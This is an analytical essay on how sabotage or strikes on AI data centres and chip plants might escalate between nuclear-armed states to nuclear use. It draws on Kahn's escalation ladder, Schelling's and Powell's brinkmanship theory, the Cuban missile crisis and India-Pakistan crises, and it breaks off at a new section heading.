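# How attacks on AI infrastructure could escalate to nuclear war, and how the paths are modelled

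## The steps between a damaged data centre and nuclear use

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres that train or run AI models, the plants and firms that make their chips, and the power and cables they depend on. Some strategists fear that an attack on it could start a conflict between nuclear-armed states that ends in nuclear use. This has never happened. They draw on Cold War theory about how crises escalate, later work on cyber conflict, and the expectation that advanced AI may shift military power between states.

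Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes that expectation seriously. He writes that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might let its first owner disable an enemy's command systems. He also allows that its effects might take years or decades to spread, as electricity's did. Even a government unsure which will happen may be frightened enough to prefer wrecking a rival's project early.

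Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, are competing in this way. Blue's largest training site shuts down, and much of its equipment is beyond repair. Blue's intelligence services conclude that Red was responsible, and Blue fires cruise missiles at a military base on Red's coast. Red strikes the airfields from which it expects the next attack, and Blue's allies join the war. Some weeks later, one government uses a nuclear weapon because it is losing the war or fears losing its nuclear forces.

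The chain can start when Red's leaders decide that slowing Blue is worth the danger, when a Red unit acts without orders, or when the site has a fault that Red did not cause. The next step is for Blue to blame someone. Herbert Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) separates technical attribution, which uses clues at the scene, from all-source attribution, which adds everything else a government knows and produces a judgement, not a proof. Attribution is harder when the method is new, when the intruder leaves no traces and tells no one, when no political quarrel points to a culprit, and when the victim has to respond quickly. These conditions rarely all hold at once, so Lin does not think attribution is hopeless. But he warns that a government that already suspects its rival will find evidence that seems to confirm the suspicion whether or not the rival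 did anything, and can explain a lack of traces as a sign of the rival's skill.

Next, Blue must choose to use force. Lin lists ways to punish an intruder, from economic sanctions and a break in diplomatic relations to a counter-attack through the network and cruise missile strikes, and most of them lead away from war. If Blue does fire missiles, Red must decide to retaliate when it could absorb the strike, and both governments must fail to stop the escalation. Finally, a leader must order nuclear use, or the safeguards against use without an order must fail. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the escalation ends, so the claim that an attack on a data centre "could lead to nuclear war" is of very little use without an estimate of how likely each step is.

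### Kinds of attack

The means of attack affects how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. A cyber attack works through the target's own computers and networks, and its source can be hard to identify. A kinetic attack uses physical force, and if a missile is used, the victim can usually tell where it came from. Covert sabotage may also do physical damage, but the agents hide whom they work for, so it too can be hard to attribute.

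An AI company that finds a foreign program in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is stealing information or preparing an attack. Lin distinguishes cyber attack, which alters or destroys systems or data, from cyber exploitation, which copies information and is meant to go unnoticed. Both rely on the same ways in and the same weaknesses, and they differ only in what the intruder's program does once inside. If the intruder can update that program remotely, a program used to steal files could later be used to destroy them.

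The most obvious attacker is a rival government, but a third state, a militant group or an employee might also do the damage. Rehman worries that private AI companies could spy aggressively on foreign competitors and set off a conflict that no government had planned.

Which governments have reason to respond, and why, depends on whose territory is hit. The target could be a training site in a nuclear-armed state, a chip plant in a partner's territory, or a data centre that a foreign company runs in a third country (the strikes of 2026 reached data centres in the Gulf). Rehman points out that the United States has no public policy that puts particular private companies off limits, or that extends its nuclear umbrella in wartime to the core parts of its computing infrastructure. An attacker therefore has to guess which targets are protected. Rehman calls this gap a dangerous seam in American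 deterrence and suggests that Washington name some laboratories as off limits.

### Three routes to nuclear use

Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A more destructive attack is not necessarily a greater escalation. By their account, the first firebombing of Tokyo in 1945 did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet both governments saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

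Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that it is crossing such a line and does so anyway, to win, to avoid losing, or to send a message. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is the textbook case, and a warning, since it brought the United States into the war. *Data-centre example: a state that is losing the war over its ruined training site fires one nuclear weapon to make the enemy stop.*

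Inadvertent escalation follows from an act that its author meant to carry out but did not think escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and China, whose warnings had been too subtle for Washington to understand, entered the war. *Data-centre example: a state destroys a computing site to slow a rival's research, unaware that the rival's missile-warning network shares it, and the rival takes the damage for the opening of a nuclear attack.* (Strategists call such an overlap of nuclear and non-nuclear systems entanglement.)

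In accidental escalation nobody in authority meant the act at all. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and the raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. *Data-centre example: a missile meant for a data centre goes astray and hits a nuclear base.*

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because a government taking an inadvertent step does not know it is crossing the other side's line. It needs to know where those lines are, but the other side may not want to tell it, since explaining why a data centre matters would reveal a weakness. To prevent accidents, the RAND group recommends clear rules of engagement, training and tight control of forces. Lin adds catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two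 others into fighting, for instance by attacking Blue's training site in a way that seems to come from Red.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the unintended routes deserve. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. The Korean example is compatible with this claim, since leaders on both sides authorised every step, although American leaders misjudged what one of their own steps meant to China. The argument therefore counts against scenarios in which a computer fault starts a war without leaders' authorisation, but much less against those in which a government orders a limited strike and learns afterwards that the other side did not think it limited.

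### Kahn's ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn at first wrote about escalation as though it would probably escape control. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. So in *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn set out this field's best-known image, the escalation ladder, which is an ordered list of steps from mild dispute to all-out war. The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, with six thresholds between them, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022).

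| Group | Rungs | What happens there | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Hostile gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Shows of force, mobilisation, harassing acts of violence | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Broken relations, large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Limited, local use of nuclear weapons | Central sanctuary |
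| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstrative attacks on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Large attacks, mainly on armed forces | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attacks on cities, up to "spasm" war | None |

Kahn's ladder places some nuclear use below the "no nuclear use" threshold. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", covers a weapon fired by accident or without authority, or one that a government fires deliberately and claims was an accident. Kahn put it below the threshold because he thought the other side might accept it as a limited episode. Rung 21 is what he considered the first unmistakably deliberate use since 1945. He expected it to serve more as a warning or a bargaining move than as a way to destroy forces.

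Kahn regarded the line between rungs 20 and 21 as the most important limit in war. Strategists call such a line a firebreak, meaning a widely recognised boundary at which escalation tends to stop. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn argued that no other boundary is so clear, so low on the scale of violence, or so easy to define once a war has begun. But he thought two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken it, and he expected runaway escalation to be more likely after a second or third use than after the first. The RAND group adds that even this line can blur, since an observer might mistake a very large conventional explosion for a small nuclear one.

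### Where a data centre belongs on it

A covert cyber attack on a training site best fits rung 8 of Kahn's ladder. That rung includes clandestine or unattributed acts meant to harass, confuse or weaken an opponent, according to the descriptions transcribed in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. It is two groups of rungs below nuclear use, but this placement assumes that the victim sees the attack as harassment. A government that sees its leading AI project as the foundation of its future defence may place the attack closer to rung 19, a "justifiable" attack that seriously reduces the opponent's military capability but is limited enough to look like a fair response to provocation. The sides may also disagree about when the attack began because, as Lin notes, an intruder can plant a program long before activating it.

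A missile strike could fall on a wider range of rungs. Judged by the weapon, it belongs at or just below rung 12, large conventional war, for which Kahn's examples involve thousands of soldiers. If the main fighting is in another region, it may count as rung 13, escalation in a second theatre. Judged by the target, it looks more like rung 28, attacks on property in the enemy's homeland, for which Kahn's examples are bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants. Those plants, which enriched uranium, were probably the closest equivalent to a frontier training site that a writer in 1965 could have named, because they were expensive, slow to replace and important to future military power. Rungs 12 and 28 are sixteen rungs and two thresholds apart. The comparison with rung 28 is limited, because Kahn assumed that nuclear weapons were already in use by then. Still, an attacker who judged the strike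 by the weapon and a victim who judged it by the territory hit would disagree about whether it was extraordinary.

NATO faced a mild version of this problem in Bosnia in 1995. Its planners chose cruise missiles for one attack on air defences because they suited the task. According to the RAND group, Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the weapon's first appearance as a major escalation.

Kahn's list is also too coarse at the conventional level for this subject. More than half of his rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons and only a few involve purely conventional force, so a single missile strike on a data centre and a war on the scale of Korea fall on neighbouring rungs.

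### Objections to ladders, and the reply

The Bosnian case illustrates the general objection that thresholds exist in people's minds and may differ between the two sides. The RAND group adds that people often don't form beliefs about a threshold until the event occurs, and that American analysts cannot say with certainty how their own government would respond to the destruction of its satellites. The same is very likely true of its data centres.

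In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Rebecca Hersman argues that disinformation, cyber operations and weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads have blurred the old barriers to escalation, so a conflict may jump from a low level to a strategic one without passing through the steps between. She notes that the superpowers helped to limit their Cold War contests by not attacking each other's central territory. Digital operations now routinely reach deep into that territory. Her argument is a forecast from trends, which shows that such a jump is conceivable but does not measure how often to expect one.

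The RAND group objects more simply that "you cannot fall up a ladder." Climbing takes effort, while escalation can happen by itself and is usually easier than de-escalation. They prefer the image of a climber on a treacherous slope, with the worst war at the bottom. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* (2022) points to moves that go up and down the ladder at once, such as the American decision that year to send Ukraine more weapons while promising to send no troops, and proposes a separate ladder for each conflict. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the whole literature for assuming rational choice, because leaders may not act rationally once nuclear weapons have gone off.

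Rivals have never agreed where cyber operations belong on the escalation ladder. Mishra's *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence* quotes the 2022 US National Defense Strategy, which rates the risk of inadvertent escalation in cyberspace as particularly high for this reason. But Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) report that academic studies using observed events, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, suggest this is because a state may not have the right cyber weapon when it wants to retaliate, and cannot be sure what effect its weapons will have. These findings are good evidence that ordinary hacking of AI companies will not start a war. They are weaker evidence about a cyber attack that wrecks a country's largest training site,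 because one explanation scholars give for the lack of escalation is that most cyber attacks do too little damage to matter, and this one would do a great deal.

Kahn answered much of this before his critics wrote. He called the ladder "a methodological device" that lists a strategist's options and helps in examining how crises grow and subside. It showed that many paths run from a small crisis to an all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He considered a department store elevator an equally useful image, with seven floors that each offer options of varying intensity for the decision-maker to choose from. On this view, the ladder gives analysts shared terms, so two who disagree about whether a strike on a data centre belongs at rung 12 or rung 28 can at least identify what they disagree about.

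An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review tested the ladder's vocabulary on the first eight months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some rungs were missing or came late, and the invasion (rung 12) and the break in diplomatic relations (rung 10) fell on the same day, but the article concludes that the framework worked when adapted. This is a rather easy test to pass, because an analyst who knows what happened and may skip and reorder the rungs can fit the ladder to most wars. Because it then allows any sequence, the ladder can't be used to predict which one will occur or to estimate how likely the final step to nuclear use is. People still use it despite these limits. A shorter version of Hersman's article, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls the ladder an "enduring, but increasingly unhelpful" image, yet in a study of crises with China, CSIS (2025)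 warns that Beijing "is adding rungs".

### Other ways to model the path

Analysts combine escalation ladders with other tools. The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction includes a ladder for the sabotage of AI projects, but its claim that sabotage would deter has to be supported by an argument about what each side wants. Analysts can use game theory to make such an argument. They reduce a crisis to players, choices and payoffs, then work out what each player should do given what the other may do. The theory of brinkmanship, in which a state presses its opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster, grew out of this reasoning. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs, and nobody knows how much a government would give up to keep a training site.

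Wargames put people in the roles of leaders and commanders and record their decisions, which can reveal paths that no theorist had listed. In a 2004 US Air Force game, escalation got out of control and surprised both players and controllers, which led to the RAND study. But players know that no real city is in danger. Historical comparison studies leaders who did face that danger, in crises and in attacks on other valued installations, but there are few cases, and none began with an attack on a data centre and ended in nuclear use.

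A probability tree splits the path to nuclear use into steps and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Suppose Blue's data centre is damaged and there is an even chance that Blue blames Red. If retaliation, a wider war and nuclear use each have an even chance once the previous step has occurred, the probability of the whole path is one in sixteen. These odds are invented and almost certainly far too high. If each step had a probability of one in ten, the probability of the whole path would be one in ten thousand.

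## The Cuban missile crisis and the theory of shared risk

The last step in the chain, the order to use a nuclear weapon, is the hardest to explain. If Blue and Red can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a government that uses nuclear weapons over a wrecked training site invites its own destruction, so a threat to do it sounds like a bluff. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) asks why the two arsenals don't cancel each other out. The American and Soviet arsenals did not seem to in October 1962, since the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba under American pressure.

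### The threat that leaves something to chance

The best-known answer comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, he argues that a government can credibly threaten a risk of war even when nobody believes it would start one on purpose. His example is two people in a rowing boat, one of whom won't row. If the other says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over", the threat is not believable, because he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat instead, the person refusing to row has a reason to start, since the boat may now capsize whether or not anyone wants it to.

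The risk has to be real. A government won't frighten anyone by announcing that it is 7% ready for all-out war, up from 2% yesterday. It has to do things that leave everyone less sure of keeping the fighting under control, such as sending more troops, widening the area of combat or bringing in new weapons. The government then only partly controls whether war follows. Schelling's list of what might go wrong includes false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, bad communications and misuse of authority. He adds that even a calm and orderly government makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis, when the result may depend on who happens to be in the room.

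Schelling compared brinkmanship to walking on a curved slope that gets steeper the further one goes. Neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly where he will slip. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that climbers could not scare each other by walking towards the edge if they had firm footing and full control of themselves.

Schelling thought that a country could put pressure on an enemy by fighting a limited war, even one it did not expect to win, because each expansion of the fighting made a general war more likely. So when Blue fires cruise missiles at a Red base, it destroys the base and also puts both countries into a fight that might get out of hand.

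The amount of risk matters most when the aim is to make a rival undo something. A government can stop a rival from advancing by waiting and acting only if the rival moves, but to force a retreat it often has to start the harm first and keep it going until the rival complies. No government would start a certain disaster for this purpose, but it might accept a 1% risk of disaster for each week of refusal, provided the rival can comply soon enough. Too large a risk defeats the purpose, because war may start before the rival gives in.

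One objection is that a leader has to choose consciously to use nuclear weapons, as McDermott and a co-author stress in their work on the psychology of brinkmanship. In their account, chance can enter through the leader's emotions, which can pull the decision away from the one that weighing costs and benefits would produce. If they are right, a rival who studies only the warning systems and the chain of command will misjudge the danger.

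### Critical risk

From the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied how much of this risk a government should accept before it backs down. He called this threshold the critical risk, the probability of disaster at which a government is indifferent between standing firm and backing down.

Let *w* be the value of winning, *q* the value of quitting and *d* the value of disaster, with *w* the best and *d* the worst. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if the government stands firm, and suppose that it wins if disaster does not occur. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *r*)*w* + *rd* on average, and quitting is worth *q*. The government should stand firm as long as

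(1 − *r*)*w* + *rd* ≥ *q*

*w* − *r*(*w* − *d*) ≥ *q*

*r* ≤ (*w* − *q*)/(*w* − *d*).

The right-hand side of the last line is the critical risk. Powell derives the same formula but writes losses as positive numbers, so his version has plus signs. If winning only preserves what the government already has (*w* = 0), quitting means a loss of 10 (*q* = −10) and a nuclear war means a loss of 1,000 (*d* = −1,000), the critical risk is 10/1,000, or 1%.

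In a dispute over a data centre, the risk a government will accept depends almost entirely on *q*. A government that thinks it has lost only an expensive building will accept very little. If it believes it has also lost the race to superintelligence and its future security, it may put the cost of quitting at 100 instead of 10, which raises its critical risk to 10%.

The formula describes a single gamble, but crises last for days. Suppose that each round of a crisis carries a 1% risk of disaster, independent of earlier rounds. The chance of surviving twenty rounds is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the total risk is about 18%. The government in the example should refuse that gamble, since standing firm for all twenty rounds is worth about −182 to it and quitting at the start is worth −10. But it could easily end up taking the gamble one round at a time. Each new round adds only a 1% risk, which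 is just tolerable if the rival seems about to give in, and the risks of earlier rounds have already passed.

To keep the total within its critical risk, a government would have to hold the risk in each round far lower, as the last column shows.

| Value of quitting | Value of disaster | Critical risk | Risk per round that accumulates to it over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
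| −100 | −1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| −10 | −10,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% |

(Winning is worth 0 in every row.)

No leader can measure risks this small during a crisis. Ellsberg (1968) conceded in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that the payoffs are no easier to measure. He listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would also harm the blackmailer: make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem or be irrational. But because payoffs and risks are subjective, he regarded successful blackmail as an art outside the scope of logic.

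### Powell's brinkmanship models

Ellsberg's formula takes the risk as given. In a crisis, the risk depends on how long both sides refuse to back down, and Powell modelled that choice in his 1990 book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, and in papers before and after it. In the 2003 version, the probability of losing control of events rises as the crisis continues, and each state decides when to back down. Powell calls a state's critical risk its resolve.

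If both states know which is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state knows it would eventually have to back down and prefers to do so before running any risk. Crises happen when each state thinks it is probably the more resolute one. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both run the amount of risk that the loser bid, because both are exposed to the danger until the loser quits.

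States in this model stop well short of their critical risk. In one of Powell's illustrative examples, each state sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%. Holding on longer would add to the danger and only somewhat improve its chance of winning. The risk of war is greatest when the balance of resolve is hard to judge, and it falls once one side is clearly more resolved. This is a concern for AI infrastructure because governments have had very little practice in judging how much risk a rival would accept over a training site.

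Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, shows that the more determined side may not win, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail.

Military strength plays almost no part in these models, although leaders argue about it a great deal in a crisis. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), also by Powell, adds a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more force also makes the fighting more likely to go nuclear. A challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The paper also gives a mathematical form to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states which feel safe from all-out nuclear war feel freer to fight small wars. A further model, in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), describes states fighting a conventional war over an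 asset, which could be a province or a chip plant, while knowing that the war could escalate by accident into a strategic nuclear exchange.

### October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began to place about 40 missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 and 15 October. According to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), President Kennedy's advisers at first seriously considered only military options: an air strike on the missiles, a wider air strike, or an invasion. They came to favour a naval blockade partly because the civilians wanted a small strike and the military chiefs said they would rather do nothing than carry out one so limited. The blockade won a straw vote by 11 to 6. Kennedy announced it on 22 October, and it took effect two days later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita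 Khrushchev, announced that he would dismantle the missiles.

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that lasts thirteen days. They reject the simpler account that Kennedy threatened nuclear war and Khrushchev gave in, because Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if he had foreseen this. In their model, either side can concede each day. If neither does, a catastrophe occurs with a probability that rises daily and that the players can lower only by conceding. Neither side knows how much the other fears war, so the leaders who fear it most concede early and only the tougher ones remain.

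On the last day of this game, war is certain unless somebody concedes. If winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10, a leader for whom war would cost 1,000 should defy his rival on that day only if he is at least 99% sure the rival will give in. (Defying has to be worth at least as much as conceding, which requires a cost of war no greater than 10 + 10 × 0.99/0.01, or 1,000.) The paper's "frighteningly high" estimates of the danger depend on the payoffs and daily probabilities, which had to be assumed.

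The two leaders controlled much of what happened. Kennedy rejected an air force appeal for a strike and, in the second week, repeatedly chose the mildest option he was offered. His navy let a tanker through without boarding it and inspected the freighter *Marucla* only cursorily. The Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, stopped or turned back the ships carrying the longer-range missiles. It ordered its commander in Cuba to meet any attack with everything except nuclear weapons. It also twice prepared, then cancelled, orders that would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion.

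But on Saturday 27 October they lost control of events. The Soviet submarine B-59 was near the blockade line with a nuclear torpedo on board. The US Navy, which did not know about the torpedo, spent the day dropping signalling charges to make submarines surface (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Inside B-59 the temperature was above 50 degrees Celsius and the air was foul.

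Accounts of what happened next differ. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, said in 2002 that three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In a more recent reconstruction by the historian Serhii Plokhy, retold by Dixit and colleagues, B-59 had already surfaced in the dark when American aircraft dropped flares beside it. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. A signal officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which kept Arkhipov outside long enough to see an American destroyer signal an apology. Arkhipov told the captain, who cancelled the order.

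In 1997 Arkhipov gave a calmer account, since published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. He played down both his role and how near the captain came to firing. He said that the aircraft's searchlights had blinded the captain, who might have dived by instinct, and that nobody on board would then have asked whether the planes were shooting at the submarine or around it. The various accounts contradict each other in detail, but in all of them the outcome depended on a few frightened men whom neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could reach.

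On the same day, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba after a local Soviet commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Fidel Castro had meanwhile told his own gunners to fire at American planes, and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to stop. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. By one account, the American air force general Curtis LeMay also sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points without Kennedy's permission, to where Soviet radar would see them, but the Soviet forces stayed calm.

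Perhaps the gravest unknown was whether Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba. American surveillance had spotted launchers for short-range nuclear rockets by Friday. The warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, but American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). On the Saturday, Kennedy's advisers were planning an air strike for early the next week and expected an invasion to follow, which would have sent troops against nuclear weapons whose presence they had not confirmed.

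Much of this fits Schelling's theory. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading American officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision, accepted some risk of it, and consciously manipulated that risk to affect Soviet options. The theory does not require leaders to enjoy danger, since they can hate raising the risk but hate backing down even more. Some critics have nonetheless taken the leaders' obvious caution as evidence against it.

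Some of the worst dangers could not have put pressure on anyone because they were hidden. Khrushchev could not use the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 to frighten Kennedy, because Kennedy didn't know it was there. A hidden risk adds to the chance of war without helping to end the crisis, so a government that has decided to accept a 1% chance of war may be facing a much higher one. Ellsberg worked on the crisis as a junior analyst and thought war very unlikely. He later decided he had been wrong, because he had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

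The settlement also had causes other than fear. The Presidium had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to trade the missiles for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and was looking for better terms. Kennedy's final offer included that promise, and he privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey within months. Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before this offer reached him, though it strengthened his decision.

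The crisis's peaceful ending is weak evidence of how large the risk of war was. Schelling points out that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. A crisis with an 18% risk of war would end peacefully 82% of the time.

### India and Pakistan: Kargil and May 2025

The only shot fired between American and Soviet armies in 1962 was the missile that hit the U-2. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other more openly on a few occasions, as China and the Soviet Union did on their border in 1969. A 2026 paper on nuclear signalling from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, counts six militarised crises between India and Pakistan from their nuclear tests in 1998 to May 2025. The theory applies differently to these crises than to Cuba. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes brinkmanship as one of four models of nuclear crises, distinguished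 by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Where leaders can control it, there is less shared risk to exploit.

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked them with infantry, artillery and, from late May, aircraft, but its government forbade the pilots to cross the line. On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, wrote in his memoirs that the country's nuclear capability was not yet operational, so it is unclear how far Pakistan was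 signalling or preparing to use nuclear weapons, if it was doing either. India retook several of the most important heights. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw, and the fighting ended later that month.

The crisis of May 2025 spread over a much wider area and involved a much wider range of weapons. On 22 April gunmen killed more than two dozen people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On the night of 6 May India struck at least nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, which it described as militant bases, according to The Diplomat's *Crisis Without Closure* (2025). Four days of air strikes, missiles, drones and cyber operations followed. Pakistan fired Fatah ballistic missiles on the night of 9 May. At about 2.30 the next morning India hit the Nur Khan airbase, according to The Express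 Tribune's *Military notes of Indo-Pak conflict*, which gives a Pakistani view of the fighting. The base is in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Much else about the four days is uncertain, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* warns that misinformation and a severe shortage of public data hinder analysis.

Pakistan's main nuclear signal was to announce, as it retaliated, that the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear arsenal, would meet. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls this a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. The defence minister quickly distanced himself from the report, according to The Citizen's *The Nuclear Edge*. Pakistan had used the same signal in February 2019, after an Indian air strike at Balakot. A ceasefire on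 10 May ended the fighting. President Trump said that American mediation had prevented a nuclear conflict, while India maintains that the two armies settled it directly.

Schelling's theory explains part of this. A meeting of the National Command Authority signals that someone might deliberately choose to use nuclear weapons, which is different from raising the shared risk of a war neither side chooses, or what Schelling called rocking the boat. The fighting near Rawalpindi did raise that risk, whatever India intended. If the danger influenced anyone, it may have been Washington, which wanted the fighting to stop and could press both sides. The Express Tribune reports speculation that the first use of the Fatah missiles prompted the Americans to get involved. The formal models have only two players, so they omit the American role.

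*Threading the Needle* (2025) offers a rival explanation in which coercion requires much less danger. It argues that limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent when they offer real military success and stay below the thresholds that the challenger does not want to cross. India's fighting at Kargil seems to fit this explanation, since its army was retaking the peaks without crossing the Line of Control. India's air strikes in 2025 fit less well, because the list of targets kept growing.

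The two crises show that nuclear-armed states can bomb each other and stop, but not that the next pair will. According to a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India widened and intensified its responses across the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan's responses grew stronger in the last two. Each government may have learnt from the previous crisis that it could go a little further, which is the inference Schelling warned against in his remark about roulette. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new rocket force modelled on China's. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) predicts that the force will increase the scope for conventional war and reduce the scope for nuclear confrontation. That would raise the nuclear threshold, but it would also give the two armies more ways to hurt each other before they reach it.

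### Does a larger arsenal help?

In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. The United States also had stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so this case alone can't show which advantage mattered. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in a crisis, and they reached opposite conclusions.

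Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises after 1945, drawn from the widely used International Crisis Behavior dataset. The state with the larger arsenal won more often. Kroenig's explanation, which fits the critical-risk formula, is that a state with more weapons could destroy more of its enemy's forces and would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk. In the earlier example, if the harm from war falls from 1,000 to 500, the critical risk doubles to 2%.

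Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked instead at more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by force, that an opponent change its behavior or give something up. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than those from other states, and a larger arsenal did not help.

Part of the disagreement is about the theory. A commentary at Good Authority objects that Kroenig never convincingly explains why superiority matters. Once both sides can destroy each other, extra warheads hardly change how bad the war would be. If extra warheads reduced the harm from 1,000 to 950, the critical risk would rise from 1% to 1.05%, which no leader would notice. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, discusses both studies and focuses on whether a state's forces would survive a first strike rather than on how many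 weapons it has.

The rest of the disagreement is about whose data better suit the question. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, which closed a round of online exchanges on this, Kroenig (2013) distrusted the data on threats because they implied that conventional strength doesn't help either, and he thought strong states usually get their way. But bargaining theory predicts that result, which Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) defended in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, because a strong state will ask for more, and a bigger demand is easier to refuse.

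Both sides of the debate have few crises to work with. Several of Kroenig's 52 pairings come from the same crisis, so they are not independent, and the coding of a few cases strongly affects the results. Cuba counts as an American victory, although the Soviet Union won a promise not to invade the island and the removal of the missiles in Turkey.

Selection is a worse problem, and more data of the same kind would not fix it, because governments choose which crises to enter. If everyone can see that one side is stronger and will prevail, the weaker side gives way in advance, as in Powell's model, and no crisis is recorded. The recorded crises then include an unusual number of weaker states with strong reasons to fight, so the data would understate the benefit of superiority. But if stronger states start only the crises they expect to win, the data would overstate it. Nobody knows which effect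 is larger. Neither dataset can support the further claim that the side with more warheads could safely bomb the other's data centres, because both record who got their way but not how close the two sides came to war.

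## Which attacks nuclear-armed states say they might answer with nuclear weapons

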